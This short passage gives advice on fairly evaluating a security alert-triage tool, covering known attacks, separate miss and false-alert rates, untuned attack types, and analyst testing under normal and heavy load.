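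A fair trial needs known attacks, either ones the organisers planted or ones a later investigation confirmed. The organisers should report the share of attacks missed separately from the share of harmless alerts closed, and count an attack as missed only if none of its alerts reached a person. They should include types of attack that nobody used to design or tune the tool. Analysts should also work through comparable cases with and without the tool, at normal and heavy load, because a tool that helps them when they are rested may lead them to approve its output without checking when they are tired.
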